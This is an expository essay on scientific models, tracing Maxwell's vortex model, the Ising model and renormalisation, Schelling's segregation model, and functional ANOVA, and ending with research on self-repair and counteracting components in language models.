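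A charging capacitor, two metal plates separated by a gap, shows what the term does. Charge flows along the wire to one plate and away from the other, but none crosses the gap. Without the new term, the law gives two values for the magnetic field around the wire, depending on whether the calculation uses a surface that cuts the wire or one that passes through the gap. With the term, the two values agree because the displacement current in the gap equals the current in the wire. Physicists now justify the term this way, without referring to Maxwell's cells.

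A medium that has both density and stiffness can carry waves. In an elastic solid, waves that vibrate from side to side travel at √(*m*/*ρ*), where *m* is the stiffness and *ρ* the density. To get the stiffness of his cells, Maxwell needed the ratio between two units of charge, which Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had already measured. One unit is defined by the force between charges at rest, and the other by the magnetic force between currents. The square of a charge equals force × distance² by the first definition and force × time² by the second, so the ratio between the units is a distance divided by a time, or a speed. In Maxwell's model, this is the speed of the side-to-side waves in air.

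Maxwell told Faraday that the speed came to 193,088 miles per second, and that Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light at 193,118. This agreement, to about one part in 6,000, was partly luck, since both figures were well above the true speed of 186,282. In the 1865 paper, which physics.info reprints in part, Maxwell gave the same result as 310,740,000 metres per second but put Fizeau's measurement at 314,858,000. The gap had grown to 1.3 per cent, but the agreement was still too close to ignore.

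Maxwell saw that people might suspect him of fitting the theory to the answer, so he assured Faraday that he had worked out the formulae in the country before he saw Weber's number. Bernoulli, by contrast, had chosen the density of his vortex to match Kepler's law. The French physicist Pierre Duhem later argued that Maxwell had left out a factor of 2 under the square root, and with that correction the cells would give only about 137,000 miles per second. The objection affects the cells more than the theory, because in 1865 Maxwell obtained his original speed from his field equations without using the stiffness of a solid.

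Maxwell concluded cautiously from the coincidence that there was now strong reason to believe, "whether my theory is a fact or not", that light and electromagnetism share one medium. He also derived the prediction that an insulator's capacity for electric induction equals the square of its refractive index, apart from a small magnetic correction. This fails badly for water, whose refractive index of 1.33 gives 1.8, while the measured value in a steady electric field is about 80. Water molecules turn to follow a steady field but cannot keep up with the rapid vibrations of light, and Maxwell's cells had nothing that corresponds to a turning molecule.

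### What Maxwell kept in 1865

Maxwell's next paper, "A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field", has no cells and no idle wheels. He used a method from Joseph-Louis Lagrange that predicts a connected system's motion from its energy, even if nobody knows how the parts connect. Maxwell later compared this to bell-ringers who cannot see the machinery above the ceiling. They can pull the ropes to find out how each one affects the others, which is all they need to predict how the ropes will move.

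The historian Edmund Whittaker wrote in 1910 that Maxwell had now shown his system without the scaffolding he had used to build it. Longair likewise describes the mechanical models as "stripped away". Mendoza Urán (2026), in *The Whittaker-Maxwell Scaffolding*, objects that Maxwell removed much less. Maxwell still assumed an elastic medium, or ether, that fills space and has moving parts. He insisted that the energy of the field is mechanical energy and asked readers to take him literally. He even introduced another machine, comparing the momentum of a current to that of a fly-wheel. He evidently thought that a true mechanism existed, since in 1867 he told his friend Peter Guthrie Tait that the vortex mechanism was to the true mechanism "what an orrery [a clockwork model of the planets] is to the Solar System".

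Mendoza Urán prefers to call the model a template, like the paper pattern from which a metalworker cuts a sheet. The worker throws the paper away, but its shape remains in the metal. Several quantities in the equations did begin as parts of the machine:

| In the model of 1861–62 | In Maxwell's theory | In physics today |
|---|---|---|
| Spin of the cells | Magnetic field *H* | A field in which nothing spins |
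| Density of the cells | Magnetic permeability | A measured constant |
| Flow of idle wheels | Electric current | A flow of charge |
| Idle wheels shifting against elastic cells | Displacement current | In empty space, a changing electric field |
| Waves in an elastic solid | Light | Waves in the fields themselves |

This is good evidence that the model shaped the theory. Mendoza Urán also treats the curl, the measure of circulation in the equations, as a trace of the spinning cells, but that is less convincing. By Longair's account, Maxwell had the equivalent relations in 1856, when he was still using the imaginary fluid. Mendoza Urán adds that without the cells, the theory could no longer explain some things, such as why permeability exists at all. But those explanations were false, so physics lost little by giving them up.

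Later physicists moved further from mechanical models than Maxwell had. In 1887–88 Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves with electric sparks and showed that they reflect and bend like light. He also said that Maxwell's theory is Maxwell's system of equations. After Einstein's work of 1905, most physicists gave up the ether as well. The agreement between Maxwell's calculated wave speed and the measured speed of light had supported his correct claim that light is electromagnetic. It gave much weaker support to an elastic medium, since the equations predict the same speed without one.

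### Kelvin's demand and Duhem's complaint

In his 1884 Baltimore lectures, Kelvin said that he could understand a thing only if he could make a mechanical model of it all the way through, and that he could not grasp the electromagnetic theory of light because he could not make such a model of it. By this standard, Maxwell's theory had become harder to understand as it became more general.

Duhem thought that such models were aids to the imagination and had no place in a finished theory. He complained that British physicists built one mechanism for one group of facts and another for the next, without caring whether the two were compatible. He compared opening a British book on electricity, with its pulleys, cords and drums, to walking into a factory. He also did not accept that the mechanisms explained anything. According to Liston (2017), in *Duhem*, he held that a physical theory should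 give a natural classification of phenomena rather than try to explain them. *Duhem on Maxwell* adds that he objected for the same reasons to some mathematical models, including the use of vector algebra.

Duhem was right that Maxwell's vortex cells do not explain magnetism. They show only how a mechanism could possibly produce it (a "how-possibly" explanation), and Maxwell said much the same to Tait. But Duhem's critics have the better case about how theories are discovered, which is a separate question from what a finished theory should contain.

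Hesse replied to Duhem in 1963 with a dialogue between one of his followers and a defender of models. The defender argues that equations alone give a physicist no reason to extend them in one direction rather than another, whereas a model has a neutral analogy to explore. Maxwell's cells are a good example. Nothing in the old law for the field around a current suggests adding a term for insulators, but someone who pictures space as packed with solid cells will naturally ask whether the cells can bend.

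The philosopher and cognitive scientist Nancy Nersessian, who has studied Maxwell's reasoning at each stage, argues that he built a hybrid model that had to fit what he knew about both machines and electromagnetism, and then kept the relations that did not depend on the particular machine. The historian Daniel Siegel, whose work Mendoza Urán summarises, also concludes from Maxwell's texts that the displacement current and the electromagnetic theory of light both grew out of the vortex model.

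Descartes' screws and Maxwell's idle wheels are both invisible, and neither exists. They differ in how they were connected to anything measurable. Descartes could adjust his particles to suit each new fact, and without them his theory of magnets has no content. Maxwell's cells had to obey equations, and a measurement from an electrical laboratory fixed the speed of their waves. He told Faraday that the diameter, speed and density of the vortices were all unknown, but that one more relation among them would determine all three. When he removed the cells, he still had equations that Hertz could test.

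### The models that nobody remembers

Maxwell's success shows that someone can reason from a false mechanism to a true equation, and Descartes' account of the magnet shows that a mechanism can fit many facts and still be wrong. Each is a single case, so neither shows how often such reasoning works.

Historians cannot estimate how often mechanical models succeed by counting the famous cases, because success is part of what made those cases famous. Suppose physicists propose 100 mechanical models and 5 of them lead to something true. If textbooks describe all 5 successes but only 2 of the 95 failures, a reader who counts the textbook cases will estimate a success rate of 5 in 7, or 71 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent.

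In 1867 Kelvin proposed that atoms are vortex rings in the ether, like smoke rings in air. Helmholtz had proved that a vortex in a frictionless fluid can never break up, which would explain why atoms last, and differently knotted rings might be different elements. Tait began tabulating knots, and mathematicians still value his tables. But no one derived the weight or spectrum of a single element from the theory, and Kelvin eventually gave it up. It had serious mathematics behind it and came from the same circle of physicists, in the same decade, as Maxwell's cells.

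Duhem's own use of history calls for similar caution. He drew on past theories to argue that physics should not try to explain phenomena by hidden mechanisms, and he rejected atoms. Within a few years of Duhem's main book on the subject, Jean Perrin's experiments had persuaded most physicists that atoms exist. Liston uses Duhem's arguments to test whether philosophers can safely draw general conclusions from the history of science.

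A single historical case also cannot show that the model was necessary. In 1867 the Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz published an electrical theory of light that reached almost the same results as Maxwell's without assuming any medium. Siegel's evidence concerns the route Maxwell took, and nobody can test whether he would have found another without the idle wheels.

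## Theory: why a model that leaves out almost everything can still be right

Maxwell could not know beforehand which parts of his machine he could discard. For a few very simple models, physicists can now calculate which omissions matter. The most studied of these is the Ising model of a magnet, which the German physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed in 1920 and gave to his student Ernst Ising to solve.

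### Spins on a grid

Iron atoms behave like tiny magnets, and a piece of iron is magnetic when most of them point the same way. The magnetism weakens as the iron gets hotter and disappears at about 770 °C, iron's critical temperature.

The Ising model leaves out nearly everything about the atoms, including their electrons, their vibrations and the forces between atoms that are far apart. It consists of a regular grid with a spin at each point, and a spin is just a number *s* that equals +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy of the whole grid is

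*E* = −*J* Σ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. Two neighbours that agree contribute −*J* and two that disagree contribute +*J*, so the positive number *J* sets how much energy disagreement costs. An outside magnetic field would add another term that lowers the energy of one direction.

Temperature enters the model through a rule from statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the behaviour of large bodies from that of their particles. An arrangement with energy *E* occurs with probability proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. If all four neighbours of a spin on a square grid point up, the spin needs 8*J* more energy to point down than to point up. When *kT* = 2*J*, it points down about once for every 55 times it points up, and when *kT* = 8*J*, about once for every three. Spins therefore mostly point the same way as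 their neighbours at low temperatures, and their directions become more random as the temperature rises.

Physicists want to know whether this local agreement adds up to order across the whole grid. They measure this order by the magnetisation *m*, the average of all the spins.

### An intuitive picture that fails

The easiest way to solve the model is to pretend that each spin feels only the average of the others. This is mean-field theory, which the French physicist Pierre Weiss had already used for magnets in 1907. If a spin has *z* neighbours and each has the average value *m*, the spin's energy is −*zJm* when it points up and +*zJm* when it points down. The probability rule then gives its own average as tanh(*zJm*/*kT*). But every spin is alike, so this average must also be *m*:

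*m* = tanh(*zJm*/*kT*)

For small *m*, the right-hand side is roughly (*zJ*/*kT*) × *m*. The only solution is *m* = 0 when *zJ*/*kT* is below 1, but a magnetised solution appears when it is above 1. The critical temperature *T*c is therefore *zJ*/*k*, or 4*J*/*k* for a square grid. Just below *T*c, the next term in the expansion of tanh gives *m*² ≈ 3(1 − *T*/*T*c), so the magnetisation grows as the square root of the distance from *T*c. Physicists call this power the critical exponent β, which is 1/2 in mean-field theory.

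This argument is wrong for a chain of spins, even though it is short and easy to picture. Each spin in a chain has two neighbours, so mean-field theory predicts a transition at a temperature of 2*J*/*k*. Ising solved the chain exactly and found no transition at any temperature above absolute zero. A break between a stretch of up spins and a stretch of down spins raises the energy by only 2*J*, however long the stretches are. At the low temperature *kT* = *J*/5, about one link in 22,000 is broken, so a chain of a million spins has around 45 breaks. The up and down stretches cancel, and a long chain has no overall magnetisation.

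Ising wrongly concluded that a three-dimensional magnet would behave in the same way. In two dimensions, reversing a square patch of side *L* breaks 4*L* links and raises the energy by 8*JL*, so large reversed patches are very rare when the grid is cold. Rudolf Peierls used this idea in 1936 to argue that a square grid becomes magnetic. Lars Onsager solved the square grid exactly in 1944 and found a critical temperature of 2*J*/(*k* ln(1 + √2)), or 2.269*J*/*k*. The mean-field value of 4*J*/*k* is 76 per cent too high.

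The mean-field exponent is further off, since the exact value in two dimensions is 1/8. The exact magnetisation is 0.69 at one per cent below the critical temperature, while mean-field theory gives 0.17 at one per cent below its own critical temperature.

Mean-field theory fails because neighbouring spins vary together. A spin inside a patch of down spins has four down neighbours, whatever the grid's average, and near the critical temperature there are patches of every size. These correlated fluctuations matter less in more dimensions. On a cubic grid, mean-field theory gives a critical temperature of 6*J*/*k*, while the true value is about 4.51*J*/*k*, and above four dimensions its exponent of 1/2 is correct. We couldn't tell from the picture of a spin responding to an average that it works in five dimensions but fails in one.

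### Averaging out the detail

The Ising model is a drastic simplification, yet physicists use it to correct another one. Their reason comes from renormalisation, a method that Leo Kadanoff outlined in 1966 and Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s.

Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, describes a simple version. It divides a square grid of spins into blocks of four and replaces each block with a single spin that points the way most of the four do, or in a random direction if they are tied. The new grid has a quarter as many spins. The next steps are to shrink it to the original spacing, work out how the new spins affect one another, and repeat the process.

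We can do something similar for a chain, and do it exactly, by removing every second spin and averaging over the two directions it could have had. The remaining spins form another Ising chain, with a weaker connection between neighbours. If *K* stands for *J*/*kT* and *K*′ is its value after the step, then tanh *K*′ = (tanh *K*)². If tanh *K* starts at 0.9, successive steps reduce it to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. Seen from far enough away, the chain looks like a row of unconnected spins, which is why it has no magnetisation. Squaring leaves the connection as strong as it was only at absolute zero, where tanh *K* = 1.

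A fixed point is a state that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has two, complete order and complete disorder. In two or three dimensions there is a third between them, and a magnet exactly at its critical temperature moves towards it. Such a magnet has patches of every size, so it looks much the same after each averaging. A slightly hotter magnet eventually drifts towards disorder, and a slightly cooler one towards order.

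The exponent β follows from how quickly grouping spins into blocks moves a magnet away from its critical point. In three dimensions, replacing each cube of eight spins with one spin multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by about 3.0 and the magnetisation by about 1.43. A magnet three times as far below its critical temperature is therefore 1.43 times as strongly magnetised. This means magnetisation grows as the distance raised to the power log 1.43 / log 3.0, which is about 0.33. More precise calculations give 0.326.

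Small-scale details fade during the same process. Suppose we add a weak force between spins two sites apart. This shifts the critical temperature, but once we allow for the shift, the remaining effect shrinks with each averaging. In three dimensions, each averaging reduces the most persistent detail to about 56 per cent of its previous size, so after ten averagings 0.3 per cent is left. By then each block is 1,024 atoms wide, still less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

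### Why a fluid has the same exponent as a magnet

Systems that reach the same fixed point belong to the same universality class and have the same critical exponents, however much their details differ. Some fluids and some magnets share a class. To compare them, we can divide a container of fluid into small cells and call a cell "up" if it holds a molecule and "down" if it is empty. Molecules attract one another, so neighbouring cells tend to match. Most cells are full in a liquid and empty in its vapour, and the difference between the two densities corresponds to the magnetisation of a magnet. This difference shrinks to zero as the fluid approaches its critical temperature.

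In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight substances, from neon to methane, and found that the difference between the liquid and gas densities followed nearly the same curve in all of them, with an exponent of about 1/3. The standard theory of fluids, which Johannes van der Waals published in 1873, ignores fluctuations, as mean-field theory does, and predicts an exponent of 1/2. The measurements had disagreed with this intuitive theory for decades before anyone could explain why.

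| System | Exponent β |
|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 0.5 |
| Ising model in three dimensions, calculated | 0.326 |
| Liquid and vapour near the critical point, measured | 0.32 to 0.33 |
| Manganese fluoride crystal, measured | about 0.33 |
| Ising model in two dimensions, exact | 0.125 |
| Potassium cobalt fluoride, magnetic in thin layers, measured | about 0.12 |
| Three-dimensional grid of spins that can point in any direction, calculated | 0.37 |
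| Nickel, measured | about 0.38 |

Nickel does not belong with the three-dimensional Ising model, because its atomic magnets can point in any direction. In manganese fluoride, which does, the crystal structure holds them close to a single line. Renormalisation predicts that the exponent depends on the directions available to the atomic magnets, the number of dimensions and the range of the forces, but not on the shape of the grid. Each spin on a flat triangular grid has six neighbours, as on a cubic grid, but the exponent is still 1/8, the same as on a flat square grid.

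The Ising model correctly describes only some properties of the systems it represents. The critical temperature depends on *J* and on the details that averaging removes, so it is 2.27*J*/*k* on the square grid and 3.64*J*/*k* on the triangular one. Nobody could use the model alone to predict that iron loses its magnetism at 770 °C, or that the difference between liquid and gaseous carbon dioxide disappears at 31 °C.

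Even the exponents seem to depend on one false assumption, that the grid is infinite. Strictly speaking, only an infinite grid has a sharp transition, and every real magnet is finite. Some philosophers conclude that the behaviour of a magnet's parts cannot fully explain the behaviour of the magnet. Saatsi and Reutlinger, in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, argue that this doesn't follow if explaining something means showing how it would have differed under other conditions. That seems right, since the transition in a finite grid is slightly blurred, and the blur shrinks as the grid grows.

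### What does the explaining?

Although physicists agree about the exponents, philosophers disagree about why such a bare model explains anything. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice started the current dispute in 2014 with a model of a flowing fluid, in which particles move on a grid of hexagons, one step at a time, in one of six directions. When particles collide and their momentum totals zero, each turns by 60 degrees. Real fluids don't work like this, but with thousands of particles and some averaging, the model reproduces their flow, including the way liquid in a pipe moves fastest in the middle.

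Most accounts of explanation attribute such a success to what the model and the fluid have in common. Here they share three features: particles affect only those nearby, collisions preserve particle number and momentum, and the fluid behaves the same way in every direction. Batterman and Rice think an explanation must also show why these features are necessary, why everything else is irrelevant, and why such different systems share them. In their view, renormalisation does all of this, and the model explains because there is an account of why the omitted details don't matter.

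In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, Lange (2015) raised three objections to the idea that a model explains a fluid because both belong to one universality class. First, the fluid should then explain the model equally well, but scientists never explain a simple model by pointing to a messy real system. Second, belonging to the class looks like another common feature, so the account may turn into the kind of common-features account it was meant to replace. Third, an explanation can be complete without explaining its own starting points. If a symmetry accounts for how a fluid flows, the explanation is no worse for leaving the symmetry's origin unexplained.

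McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, argues that Lange has misread what Batterman and Rice want to explain. On this reading, they want to explain a pattern that many different systems share, and the explanation is the mathematics that puts those systems in one class. The grid of hexagons is only another member of that class, so there is no reason to ask why it explains water but water doesn't explain it. McKenna grants that membership in the class may count as a common feature, but denies that it shows how accurate a model has to be. To Lange's last point, McKenna replies that without the mathematics, a match between the grid and a real fluid might be a coincidence, and nobody could tell how far to rely on it.

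McKenna's defence meets the first objection, but it makes a large concession by accepting that a minimal model explains nothing by itself. The reply to the last objection is less successful, because Lange was asking what an explanation has to contain. Engineers do need to know whether a match is a coincidence before they trust a model, but that concerns their grounds for believing an explanation.

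Povich also doubts that renormalisation answers the questions Batterman and Rice raise. It shows that certain details are irrelevant, but not why. For example, knowing that the cerebellum appears to be irrelevant to consciousness, despite having more neurons than the cerebral cortex, does not tell us the reason. Renormalisation also does not explain why water behaves the same in every direction while a liquid crystal does not. To explain that, physicists have to look at the crystal's molecules, which are often rod-shaped. Povich concludes that renormalisation is a way to find the features a phenomenon depends on, and that a model explains by representing those features correctly.

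The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Both accept that the grid barely resembles water, and both rely on a calculation to show that most of the differences don't matter.

### Schelling's grid

Schelling's model of segregation looks a lot like the Ising model. Both have a grid and a rule under which neighbours tend to match, and Schelling's two colours of agent resemble up and down spins, though his model also needs empty squares for the agents to move to. Some physicists have studied the two together, and Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* lists both as standard examples of toy models. But the support behind them differs greatly.

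Reutlinger and colleagues classify the Ising model as embedded, because it belongs to quantum mechanics, and Schelling's as autonomous. They consider whether anyone could defend Schelling's false assumptions without a theory of cities. One defence is that they concern only irrelevant factors, just as the shape of the grid doesn't affect a magnet's exponent. But nobody has shown that income, or ignorance of who lives nearby, makes no difference to segregation. The model of colliding traders has the same problem, since it probably matters whether people trade all their money or only some of it.

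Another defence is that the model describes a tendency that other causes may disturb. Near the ground, every falling object has a tendency to accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared. A feather doesn't fall like that, but physicists know how air resistance combines with gravity, so they can still use the tendency to explain its fall. Sociologists have no comparable law for how mild preferences combine with house prices and discrimination.

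Nguyen (2020), in *It's not a game*, replies that a model can be accurate without resembling its target, provided that people interpret it properly. He argues that toy models give up precision for generality. Schelling's grid almost always ends up segregated. We should conclude from this that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' colour is susceptible to segregation, not that Chicago must end up segregated. A city can be susceptible even if something else prevents segregation, just as smoking makes people susceptible to lung cancer even if they never develop it. Nguyen thinks it plausible that we can learn how things actually happen from models interpreted this way.

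Verreault-Julien (2023) argues in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* that each side is half right. He accepts that mild preferences have the power to segregate a city, but not that this power always explains the segregation. Suppose a fragile mug is packed so well that an ordinary knock could not break it, and someone then smashes it with enormous force. The mug breaks, but not because it is fragile. Likewise, mild preferences and segregation may both exist in a city where the preferences could have caused the segregation but did not.

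Verreault-Julien tests whether it is more than that by asking whether cities would still be segregated if people had no such mild preferences. He thinks they would. In surveys, many people want a majority of their neighbours to be from their own group, which is more than the three in eight that Schelling's rule requires. Other researchers blame discrimination in housing. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but unrelated to the origins of racial segregation in America. Schelling never claimed that individual choice mattered more than organised discrimination or income.

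The evidence doesn't quite show that mild preferences played no part. Verreault-Julien quotes the sociologist Mark Fossett, who wrote in 2006 that the data needed to separate the effects of preference and discrimination in real cities did not exist. The test can also miss a real cause if another cause would have been enough to produce the same result. But Nguyen's stronger claim needs positive evidence that preferences caused the segregation, and running the model cannot provide it, so for Chicago the model still gives only a how-possibly explanation.

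Even a claim about what is possible needs support. Philosophers often say that a toy model supports such a claim by describing a credible world, one that could be real given what we know. Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, thinks this idea needs much more development before it can explain what scientists learn from toy models.

Defenders of Schelling's model sometimes note that its result survives many changes to the rules. In *Segregation That No One Seeks*, Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2010) gave their agents a preference for being in the minority. The agents still tended to end up segregated, as long as they cared about the make-up of the wider community. The pattern is therefore less surprising, but it is also worse evidence for any one motive, because people who want opposite things can produce it. Real cities vary a great deal in how much their groups mix,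 while the model gives high segregation from almost any starting point. The Ising model's robustness is more convincing because laboratories have measured the exponent that stays the same when the model's details change.

### What a toy network would need

Researchers who explain a language model with a tiny network are in much the same position as Schelling unless they can argue that what they left out makes no difference. They have no accepted counterpart to renormalisation that shows which differences in size, training data or number of tasks leave a mechanism unchanged. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* argues that scientists often look for a simple model in the same universality class as their target. That strategy requires a way to find out what belongs to the class. Physicists who study flowing fluids as stand-ins for black holes need one too.

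Experiments can do part of this work. Researchers could train networks of many sizes, measure some property in each, and predict its value in a much larger network before measuring it there. They would have to say in advance which property they expect to carry over, since different magnets can share a critical exponent but have different critical temperatures. They would also have to vary the details that seem harmless. Few people would guess that a magnet's exponent doesn't depend on the shape of its grid but changes if its spins can tilt sideways.

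Universality also has a drawback for interpretability. Someone who knows only that an exponent is 0.326 cannot tell whether it came from xenon or manganese fluoride, because the averaging that makes the exponent reliable removes the details that distinguish them. If tiny and large networks follow the same learning curve, that could justify using one to predict the other, but it would not show that they share the circuit that interpretability researchers want to find.

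## Theory: when interacting factors defeat an intuitive picture

Physicists can leave most of a magnet's details out of a model because their effects average out. In many other systems, one factor's effect depends on the state of the others, and averaging does not remove this dependence. People still tend to explain such systems one cause at a time, as when a gardener credits a good crop partly to fertiliser and partly to watering. Statisticians can calculate how much such explanations leave out.

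### Single effects and interactions

Their method, functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance"), writes any outcome that depends on *n* independent factors as a sum:

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *f*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + … + *f*₁₂…ₙ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Here *f*₀ is the average outcome over all combinations of the factors. Each *f*ᵢ is how much that average changes when we fix factor *i* alone. Each *f*ᵢⱼ is what remains of the average with factors *i* and *j* both fixed after we subtract *f*₀, *f*ᵢ and *f*ⱼ. Higher terms follow the same pattern, up to a single term for all the factors together.

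Suppose a plot yields 10 kilos of tomatoes with no treatment, 12 with fertiliser, 14 with extra water and 24 with both. The average is 15. Fertilised plots average 18 and the others 12, so fertiliser shifts the yield by 3 kilos either side of the average, and water shifts it by 4. These single effects predict 15 + 3 + 4 = 22 kilos for the plot with both treatments, and the other 2 kilos come from the interaction. The variance of the four yields is 29, the sum of 3² for fertiliser, 4² for water and 2² for the interaction. The single effects account for 86 per cent of the variance, so a gardener who ignores the interaction can still predict the yields fairly well.

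The number of possible interactions grows quickly as factors are added. Each factor and each group of factors has its own term, so n two-state factors have 2ⁿ − 1 terms besides the average. Ten factors have 1,023: 10 single effects, 45 pairs, 120 triples and 848 larger groups. An explanation that treats causes one at a time includes only the 10 single effects. Leaving out the other 1,013 terms does no harm if they are close to zero, but the explanation sounds just as convincing if they are not.

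### A staircase light and a pair of engines

Many staircases have one light and two switches, wired so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or. Whichever way the top switch points, the light is on for one of the bottom switch's two positions, so the top switch has no effect on average, and neither does the bottom one. Their interaction accounts for all of the variance in whether the light is on. If ten switches controlled the light so that it was on when an odd number were up, there would be 1,023 main effects and interactions, and only the interaction among all ten switches would be nonzero. Someone who knew the positions of nine switches could still only guess whether the light was on.

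Flipping a single switch changes the light, so an experiment can find a cause that averages hide. When causes are redundant, however, averages can reveal what an experiment misses. An airliner with two engines can fly on either one, but not with both off. An engineer who started with both running and shut down one at a time might conclude that neither was needed. Averages show that each engine matters. The plane stays up in three of the four on-off combinations, but in all of those where a given engine is on and only half of those where it is off.

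Engineers could also test pairs of parts, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A system with 400 parts has 79,800 pairs and more than 10 million triples.

### What makes simple pictures fail, and what saves them

Feedback also hides causes. When someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat turns up the heating and keeps the room at 20 degrees, so a record of window positions and room temperatures shows no connection between them. A cause can also be hidden when its effect depends on context. Opening the window cools the house in winter and heats it during a heatwave, so the average effect over a year may be close to zero.

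Even weak interactions can matter if there are enough of them. Suppose 100 factors each contribute 1 unit of variance, and each of their 4,950 pairs contributes 0.02 units. The individual factors then contribute 100 units in total, and the pairs contribute 99. A simple picture that leaves out weak interactions is therefore reliable only when their number is also limited.

In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), the economist Herbert Simon described one way that interactions between factors can be limited. He imagined a building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions, so heat passes quickly between cubicles and slowly between rooms. Suppose a temperature difference halves every 5 minutes between cubicles and every 10 hours between rooms. After an hour, a 4-degree difference between cubicles has shrunk to a thousandth of a degree, while a 4-degree difference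 between rooms is still 3.7 degrees. In the short run each room behaves almost as if it were alone, and in the long run it affects the others only through its average temperature. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. People can explain them one part at a time because most interactions occur within the parts.

Simon expected complex systems to be like this because stable pieces survive interruptions. Suppose a watchmaker has a 1 in 100 chance of being disturbed each time he adds a part, and a disturbance ruins the unfinished piece. He will finish an assembly of ten parts 90 per cent of the time, but he will finish a watch built in one go from 1,000 parts only about once in 23,000 attempts. Training adjusts all of a neural network's weights together instead of assembling the network piece by piece, so this argument gives no reason to expect separate parts there.

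Averaging over many independent parts can also make a system simple. The average of 10,000 independent quantities fluctuates only a hundredth as much as each quantity. But if every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the average fluctuates a tenth as much as each quantity, and adding more quantities barely helps. Mean-field theory goes wrong near a magnet's critical temperature because of such correlations.

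### Self-repair in language models

Language models show something that looks like redundancy. Each layer of a typical language model adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. A layer has an attention part, whose "heads" fetch information from earlier words, and a block of neurons called an MLP. Because the outputs add up, researchers can calculate how much one part contributes directly to the score of the right word. They can also ablate that part and measure how much the score falls. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since ablation may also disrupt later layers.

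McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most layers of a network with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the favoured word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The network was trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts at random during training, which researchers had suspected was the source of such backups.

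McGrath and colleagues describe self-repair with a toy equation, *y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*), where *x* normally equals the input *u*. If *f* is zero when *x* = *u* and equals *u* otherwise, then setting *x* to zero leaves *y* unchanged, because *f*, which had contributed nothing, now supplies *u*.

They also found that the direct contributions of most other attention layers changed little after an ablation, and concluded that layers are "relatively loosely coupled". This is some evidence of near-decomposability. But as they point out, a layer can use what an earlier layer wrote without changing its own direct contribution. The coupling may therefore be stronger than it looks.

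Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and measured the effect on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 logits to a score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3, which is called self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of language models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the network did better without the head. They thought a single clear mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

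Some of this repair, possibly 30 per cent, happens without any backup part. The network divides the running total by a measure of its size before reading off the scores. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the division magnifies what is left. Suppose the right word scores 15, and removing a head that contributes 0.5 magnifies the rest by 2 per cent. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

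### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that self-repair does follow a simple rule, and that earlier researchers missed it because an ablation tests only one point. Suppose an important neuron adds 10 to a score, and a later neuron subtracts 40 per cent of whatever the first one supplies. Together they add 6. Ablating the first neuron removes both contributions, so the score falls by 6, even though the first neuron's direct contribution was 10. The later neuron seems to have repaired the difference of 4, but it has only stopped subtracting that amount.

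To tell a backup from a counterweight, researchers have to vary the signal gradually. A backup that switches on in an emergency would show a sudden bend, while a counterweight would follow a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two "core" neurons were responsible for 53 to 57 per cent of the network's preference for the right verdict. They set the core's signal to a dose λ, where +1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the value for the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution *E* of other parts to the verdict and fitted

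*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ

where *own* does not depend on the dose, and γ is negative for a counterweight.

Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 per cent of each part's range. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. One neuron in Google's Gemma 2 opposed the right verdict by 2.1 when the core was normal and supported it by 3.9 after a large enough dose.

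The straight line makes this interaction easier to understand than Rushing and Nanda expected, because the effect of removing a counterweight depends predictably on what the core is doing. The evidence covers a narrow case, though. Ahmad and colleagues chose parts that write words for truth or falsity, and the lines stop fitting once the dose goes well beyond −1. They also found that core neurons interact. At low doses, disturbing two together moved the later parts by more than the sum of disturbing each alone, because an undisturbed neuron still carries some of the signal.

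Parts counteract one another in undamaged networks too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the running total, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of language models, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so if two layers add vectors of the same length, the second undoes about a fifth of the first. The cosine similarity of two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions is rarely more than 0.03 from zero. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

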